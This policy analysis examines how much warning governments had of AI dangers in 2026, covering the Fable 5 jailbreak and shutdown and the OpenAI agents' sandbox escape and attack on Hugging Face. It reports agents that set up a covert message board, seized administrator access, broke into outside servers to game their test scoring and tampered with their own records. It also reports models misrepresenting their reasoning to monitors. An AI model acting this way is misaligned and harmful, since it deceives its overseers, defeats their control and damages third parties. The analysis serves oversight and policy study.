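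Assuming nobody briefed officials before internal use began, they had between 9 and 42 days' notice of the limited release. The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reported that the White House stepped up its response within days of learning about the model. The earliest such step with a known date came around the end of March, which suggests that the White House, at least, had closer to 9 days' notice than 42.

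### Warning a government while suing it

Anthropic gave these briefings while it was suing the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, defended briefing the administration despite the dispute. "The government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

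The warning reached officials despite the dispute, but the dispute gave some of them a reason to doubt it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quoted one official as saying that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to win friends in the government. The suspicion was plausible, since a company can gain customers by describing its product as frighteningly powerful. But Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers could check.

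Other officials took the warning seriously. About a week before the limited release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the main AI and security companies about the danger, according to *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by the site Sarkariforms, describes what seems to be the same call. A White House briefing had helped alarm Vance, who worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not protect.

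### Banks, allies and the rest of the government

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 partners under a repair programme called Project Glasswing. The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risk and were preparing for it. JPMorgan Chase was already a Glasswing partner.

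The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's main banks on 10 April. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey named it as a risk in a New York speech on 15 April, and the Bank was arranging an emergency briefing for chief executives, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. It is not clear whether anyone had warned either central bank before 7 April. UK AISI tested the model in April, so at least one part of the British government had direct evidence of what it could do.

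Information reached American states more slowly. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin dated 28 April, dates the limited release to 14 April, a week after it happened. The centre was probably relying on second-hand reports. It is part of the Office of Emergency Services, but there is no public record of whether Anthropic had sent that office a summary of internal risk covering Mythos Preview.

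Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*.

| Who | Earliest known date | Compared with the limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff in general | 24 February | 6 weeks before |
| Anyone who read the news | 26 March | 12 days before |
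| Top US officials | 29 March or earlier | At least 9 days before |
| Heads of the largest US banks | 7 April | Same day |
| Bank of Canada and Canadian banks | 10 April | 3 days after |
| Chief information officers of US agencies | 7 and 8 May | A month after |
| Members of the House Homeland Security Committee | Mid-May | More than 5 weeks after |

The dates from 7 April onwards are dates of meetings, and most attendees had presumably read about the model by then. But a briefing on how to defend particular systems is more useful to an agency's head of computing than a newspaper article.

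Officials who had heard about the model often could not use it. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA, which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, but that the agency still lacked access two weeks after the release. The NSA was using the model by then. CISA received access only around June, and Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had not yet told the agency clearly how to use the model.

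The sectors that had worried Vance also had to wait. The White House asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos Preview to more organisations, according to the Journal. On 2 June the company added about 150 new partners, including water, power and healthcare organisations. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

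Defenders gained most of their extra time from Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. The briefings gave officials between nine days and six weeks' notice of the limited release, and the public could not use a model of this class until nine weeks after that release. Despite the restriction, unauthorised outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

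### What officials knew about Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check its users' requests and block those that look like hacking. A method of getting past safeguards like these is called a jailbreak.

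To judge the danger of Fable 5, an official therefore had to know both what the model could do without its safeguards and how well those safeguards would hold. The government had at least some information on both. It had known about Mythos Preview for more than two months. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

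The government also knew the date. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic has gone further and said it had explicit approval to release the model, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Axios quotes no official who confirms this. The difference between approval and a lack of objection matters because an official who receives a notice and says nothing may not have formed a view.

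Some officials seem to have expected more of a say. In April, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic was holding back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to honour Trump's executive order on early access. But when Fable 5 came out, the order was only a week old and officials had not yet finished the framework for its voluntary reviews, so it is unclear exactly what Anthropic should have done.

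### The shutdown

Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Amazon told the administration about this on the evening of 11 June, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon reports the jailbreak to officials |
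| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
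| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both models |

The worldwide shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call. The government used export controls, which normally restrict sending goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

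Accounts of 12 June differ on how much Anthropic knew. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with the company for hours that morning before the deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the call that gave it a 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning pressing the company to withdraw the model without explaining why they thought it was dangerous. Anthropic also complained that the written order contained no details.

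### How serious was the finding?

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude at least as much as its model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that any jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious. Officials also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

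Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It denied refusing to resolve the matter. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would prevent any new frontier model from being released, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

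Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris thought Fable 5 had done what defenders need an AI model to do. Anthropic had supplied the report, so the review was not fully independent, but unlike most people commenting on the dispute, Moussouris had seen the evidence.

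Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrow technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, but others should be able to repeat them fairly easily.

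They do not fully answer Sacks's concern about what else might get through. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak for a model like Fable 5. It planned to make such a jailbreak very hard to find, watch for attacks and stop them quickly. An official who heard on a Thursday evening that Amazon had got past the safeguards within two days of the launch could reasonably have wondered whether that plan was working. Amazon's finding was weak evidence of a broader flaw in the safeguards, but officials had only a few hours to assess it.

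They also had no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first point, because other models could already do everything it unlocked. A universal jailbreak would score high on the first two points. If such a scale had existed in June, officials and the company could at least have used the same criteria in their argument.

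### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. The Commerce Department led the technical talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a less prominent role, which helped reduce the friction. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had made significant progress and could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

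The government restored the version with fewer safeguards first. This was understandable, since the government knew who the partners were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after users had lost it. The company had not made the model immune to jailbreaks in general, and still thought this was probably impossible. So the government accepted the kind of risk it had cited when it shut the model down, though with one known gap closed and a promise of closer cooperation.

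### Why notice was not enough

Before 9 June, the government knew the launch date, had a good idea of the model's abilities and had taken part in testing the safeguards. Most of the disclosure laws would have given it much less. But it apparently had not decided how strong the safeguards had to be. If it had, officials could have objected before the launch, or compared Amazon's report with their standard to see whether the report changed anything.

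The people who tested the model also worked in a different part of the government from those who shut it down. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, their view either did not reach the officials deciding whether to shut the model down or did not persuade them.

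Amazon raised the alarm, and the government cannot count on having such a source again. Amazon had access to Fable 5, skilled researchers and a chief executive who could call the Treasury secretary. It had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which gave it a reason to keep quiet. At least five other companies called officials with concerns that Thursday evening or Friday morning. According to a Politico source cited by Nolan, the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, officials deserve some credit for seeking a second opinion, although they sought it too late to act before the launch. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter.

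Anthropic has since promised to expand the government's early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign its own engineers to help the government's testers and to tell officials when it learns of a significant jailbreak. This should bring information to the government sooner. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the shutdown could make AI companies less open with officials. A company that expects a 90-minute deadline has a reason to volunteer less information.

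The administration also changed how it handled launches. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release, which another source called "a de-facto licensing regime". Two weeks after the shutdown, officials objected to GPT-5.6 before its public release instead of waiting for another company to find a problem.

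## Would a government learn of danger from models used only inside a company?

A government would learn of danger from a model used only inside a company if the company chose to report it, an employee or a victim came forward, or journalists found out. No law guarantees that any of this will happen before the harm does. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another firm. No government is known to have heard about the signs in that time. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about weaknesses in internet encryption before telling the public.

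### Rules that start at release

Most disclosure rules tie their deadlines to a model's release, including the rules for California's transparency reports, the EU's model reports and the American early access period. If a company never releases a model, none of these deadlines arrives.

Two duties can apply earlier, but neither helps much with models used only inside a company. The EU requires notice that a large model is in training, though this may not cover a model that its developer never intends to sell. California requires large developers to summarise any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* tells companies to submit these summaries along with their incident reports. But the law sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident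 Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty of this kind can give companies an incentive to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all.

A model can do harm without being released. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might get out of a test and attack outsiders. Companies also switch off safeguards when they test for hacking ability. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack described below as unsafe, but its internal tests ran without them.

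Withholding a dangerous model keeps it away from criminals, but release triggers most disclosure, so a company's caution can also leave officials less informed. A government that relied on release rules would hear least about the models that most worried their developers.

### What the companies hold back

Companies sometimes disclose these models anyway. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and it appeared more powerful than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. It also admitted it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An official reading the report would learn that a stronger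 model existed, but would get little help in judging what it could do.

By November the gap seemed wider. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some people in the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

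OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

The article relied on anonymous sources and included no test results, so its warning was general. It gave officials good reason to ask questions but no basis for choosing a defence. There is some public evidence of what the hidden models can do, at least in mathematics. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

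Members of Congress reacted to the article within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Their reactions suggest these two lawmakers had no better source than the press.

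### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The clearest case of danger from an internal model is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release.

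This timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store. More notes follow, and the store becomes a message board |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. A team at OpenAI notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
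| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the store |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
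| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. The two organizations counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving its problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic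 scoring worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

OpenAI's staff first noticed forbidden activity about 46 days before the break-in. The first alert came 14 days before, and the second came 6 days before. OpenAI only needed to stop the tests, and it did so soon after it looked into the third alert. The lead time was therefore much longer than the response time, unlike in the example of the water utilities.

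Nobody used that time well, because the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand the signs. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know the message board was significant. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

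Those signals are easy to pick out afterwards, as Wohlstetter found with Pearl Harbor. OpenAI often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. This is a fair excuse for missing a few odd notes in May, but a weaker one for what staff did in July. On 5 July they knew that agents had taken control of part of the company's own network, and two days later they restarted the hacking tests.

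OpenAI now uses AI systems to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An engineer could stop a test in that time, but an official could hardly receive a report, understand it and persuade the company to act. When a danger develops this quickly, a government probably gains more by making sure that companies can stop their own models than by waiting to be warned.

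### What officials knew

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack does not mention notifying any government. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, but it gives no dates. OpenAI may have warned a government privately before the attack, but there is no public sign that it did.

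GPT-5.6 was under federal review at the time, so a lack of contact would not explain why officials received no warning, if they received none. The first alert came on 27 June, the day after the limited release that officials had requested. The general release came on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Nobody has said publicly whether the reviewers heard about either alert. Officials who knew that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's network would have had good reason to ask about it before the public release. An early access agreement lets the government test a model, but officials may still not learn what the same model is doing in the company's own tests at the time.

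The first government agency to learn of the attack probably heard about it from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies" but does not name them. According to a source in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch to say that its agent was responsible. The FBI declined to comment. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) points out that the date of the call was still unknown at the end of July.

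Hugging Face could tell the authorities that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but until 20 July it could not tell them whose agent it was. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face is an AI company that noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI systems and used others to analyse over 17,000 recorded actions. Another victim, such as a small hospital, might not have noticed the attack and so would have had nothing to report.

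Reuters published its account a month before OpenAI's technical report, and the two differ in several details:

- Reuters' sources dated the agent's first attempt to break out to around 9 July. OpenAI's report has agents reaching the internet on 8 July, and also in May.
- Reuters reported that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI adds its enquiry of 17 July, which it made as a customer.
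- Reuters could not find out why OpenAI's staff had searched their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July prompted its investigation.
- One source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, though Reuters could not link this to the attack.

OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters story but did not identify them when asked. Most of the differences between the two accounts are small, and in both, OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

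The outside review did not cover the first sighting in May. Forlini says it covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says the period began on 26 June. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had responded. Outsiders therefore still depend on OpenAI's own account for the most important question, which is who in the company knew what, and when.

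### Would a reporting duty have helped?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena had been a little less certain in July. Since nobody was hurt, the attack could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer, and they doubted it met all the conditions for that.

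METR and Redwood have since found that the agents tampered with records of their own actions, which makes the deception easier to establish. The exception for tests does not clearly apply, because it covers tests meant to provoke deception and this one was meant to measure hacking, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a break-in that injured nobody is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents attacking a company without instructions is about as strong a sign as anyone can expect before a catastrophe. Snow's office took the narrower view, and no court appears to have ruled.

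Even if the law had applied, the report might have come too late. California's 15-day limit runs from the discovery of the incident, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. The table shows when a report would have been due under that limit and under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, for each event that might count as the discovery.

| Discovery | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
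|---|---|---|
| 26 May, first sighting | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June, first alert | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July, second alert | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. If the first alert had triggered the reporting deadlines, California's would have fallen one day after the break-in began, and the 72-hour deadline 11 days before it. A shorter deadline can therefore give a government much earlier warning, but only if the law also covers events that have not yet hurt anyone.

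Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much the information would change officials' understanding of the risk. Companies would have to report unexpected behaviour, a new hacking ability or a serious security failure even if nobody was hurt. A company could send a short notice at once and the details later, once its engineers were no longer busy containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena also want companies to report regularly on models that the public cannot use, and states to be allowed to pass these reports to the federal government.

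The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." The worry behind this is reasonable, since security tools raise many false alarms. But false alarms are tolerable when they are easy to check, as they were for the system that detected the first Soviet nuclear test. A two-line notice on 5 July that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's network would also have been easy to check, provided the office had someone who understood it.

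In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

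OpenAI's proposal would close the largest gap, because it applies to unreleased models. But its wording focuses on harm to other companies, so it might not have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software store in late June, which was the best warning anyone had. The published wording would also require developers to monitor their models, but it does not specify whether or how quickly they would have to report their findings to the state.

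Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any such duty was working. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), although legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with redactions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

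On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents."

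An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests.

The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. But some known incidents took a long time to become public. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website the previous May.

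A court can force a company to hand over documents, which members of Congress had requested with little success. Alabama's attorney general has also sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states have asked it to preserve its records. These powers will probably reveal much more about who knew what in May and June, but months too late to warn of this attack. The threat of a lawsuit may push companies to watch their models more closely, though it could also lead employees to put less in writing.

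### The weaknesses in encryption

American officials were much better informed when the danger came from something a company had discovered. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said that they had "promptly reported" them to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

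The government had already begun to act by then. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. The agency cited recent progress in cryptographic and mathematical research. The newer encryption, designed to resist future quantum computers, uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

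The Record reported in December, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from an American briefing. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It agreed that there was no immediate threat.

This was fully advance warning, because it reached the American government before any known harm and was specific enough to act on. Outsiders can't tell how much lead time it gave, since the companies are also keeping secret when they made their discoveries. The lead time will end when someone hostile finds the same weaknesses and learns to exploit them, and that date is uncertain too. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could plausibly do so.

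The response will take a while. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and local governments will probably need longer because they have fewer engineers and older equipment.

Several things made this warning easier to give than one about escaping agents. The researchers were looking for weaknesses of this kind, so they recognised what they had found. Other experts could check the mathematics. The news also made the companies look responsible, whereas a call about the agents in June would have meant admitting that OpenAI had lost control of part of its network. These two cases suggest that voluntary reporting works better for a model's discoveries than for its developer's mistakes.

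The encryption warning still depended on the companies' goodwill, because none of the disclosure laws described earlier clearly required it. The warning also gave the American government a say in who else would know. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have had reasons to keep such a weakness secret. It did urge people to replace the vulnerable encryption, but an ally with no direct contact with the companies had to rely on the NSA's decision to do so.

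### Employees who speak up

Employees can fill some of the gap, because they know about internal models before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects only employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

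SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover an engineer who works on something else and happens to see an alarming result. An employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is serious, and the staff who handled the June alert did not think it justified stopping a test. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company is reluctant to disclose, but only if someone inside has understood the danger.

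Money gives employees another reason to keep quiet. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher named Coxon resigned after four months to warn the public, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that his resignation post had over 115 million views. In it he warned that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Giving up the shares made him more credible, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. But governments had heard such general warnings many times, and officials could not have learned from his which model to examine.

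Specific warnings are riskier for the person who gives them, because they usually involve confidential information. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

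The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the evaluator that had examined the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

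Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. A company must be able to protect secrets such as the weaknesses in encryption, and it can have good reason to dismiss someone who handles them carelessly. But employees who later see a worrying test result will not have that evidence either when they decide whether to report it, and some may conclude that silence is safer. SB 53 would not settle their doubts, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report a danger.

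## Can governments see foreign and open-weight models coming?

Governments can often tell that a foreign developer has enough chips for a large project, but they seldom know what its model can do until it is released. They get more dependable warning from the leading companies' models, where most dangerous capabilities appear first. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have recently caught up about four to seven months later. Theft of a leading model could eliminate that delay.

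### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. In its technical report on the model, the company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step before answering. On 27 January, a month after the $5.6 million figure became public, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value as investors wondered whether AI needed so many expensive chips.

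Other signs had been public for longer. In February 2024 DeepSeek published the training method it later used for R1, and in May it released V2, which shared much of V3's design. From November anyone could try a preview of R1. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece on a national security news site, adds that Chinese media had praised the company since 2023 and that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024.

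Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief reported that many leading AI developers were surprised too, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI was among them. Langan Riekhof and Lin, by contrast, wrote that the launch shocked few AI researchers. Both accounts may be right. People who read DeepSeek's papers knew the company was good, but fewer of them probably expected it to rival, at such low cost, a type of model that OpenAI had first previewed only four months earlier.

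The Cipher Brief blames the priorities of American intelligence agencies, which still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional threats. It also says analysts must clear onerous hurdles before calling an American technology company, because the agencies treat the call as foreign intelligence collection. According to The Washington Times, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis conceded in July 2025 that the agencies had not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough.

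Governments missed the signs mostly because they weren't paying attention. An analyst with a web browser could have tested DeepSeek's R1 preview in November and given officials two months' notice. Some other signs look significant only in hindsight, such as DeepSeek's office of 1,950 square metres, since plenty of Chinese start-ups had large offices. Nobody could have learned from public information how well the finished model would perform, so an agency would have needed a source inside the company to find out. Monitoring public information costs less than recruiting spies, but it works only while Chinese developers keep publishing.

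### Counting chips

A developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Sales records can therefore show roughly who can run a large project. Even classified state programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

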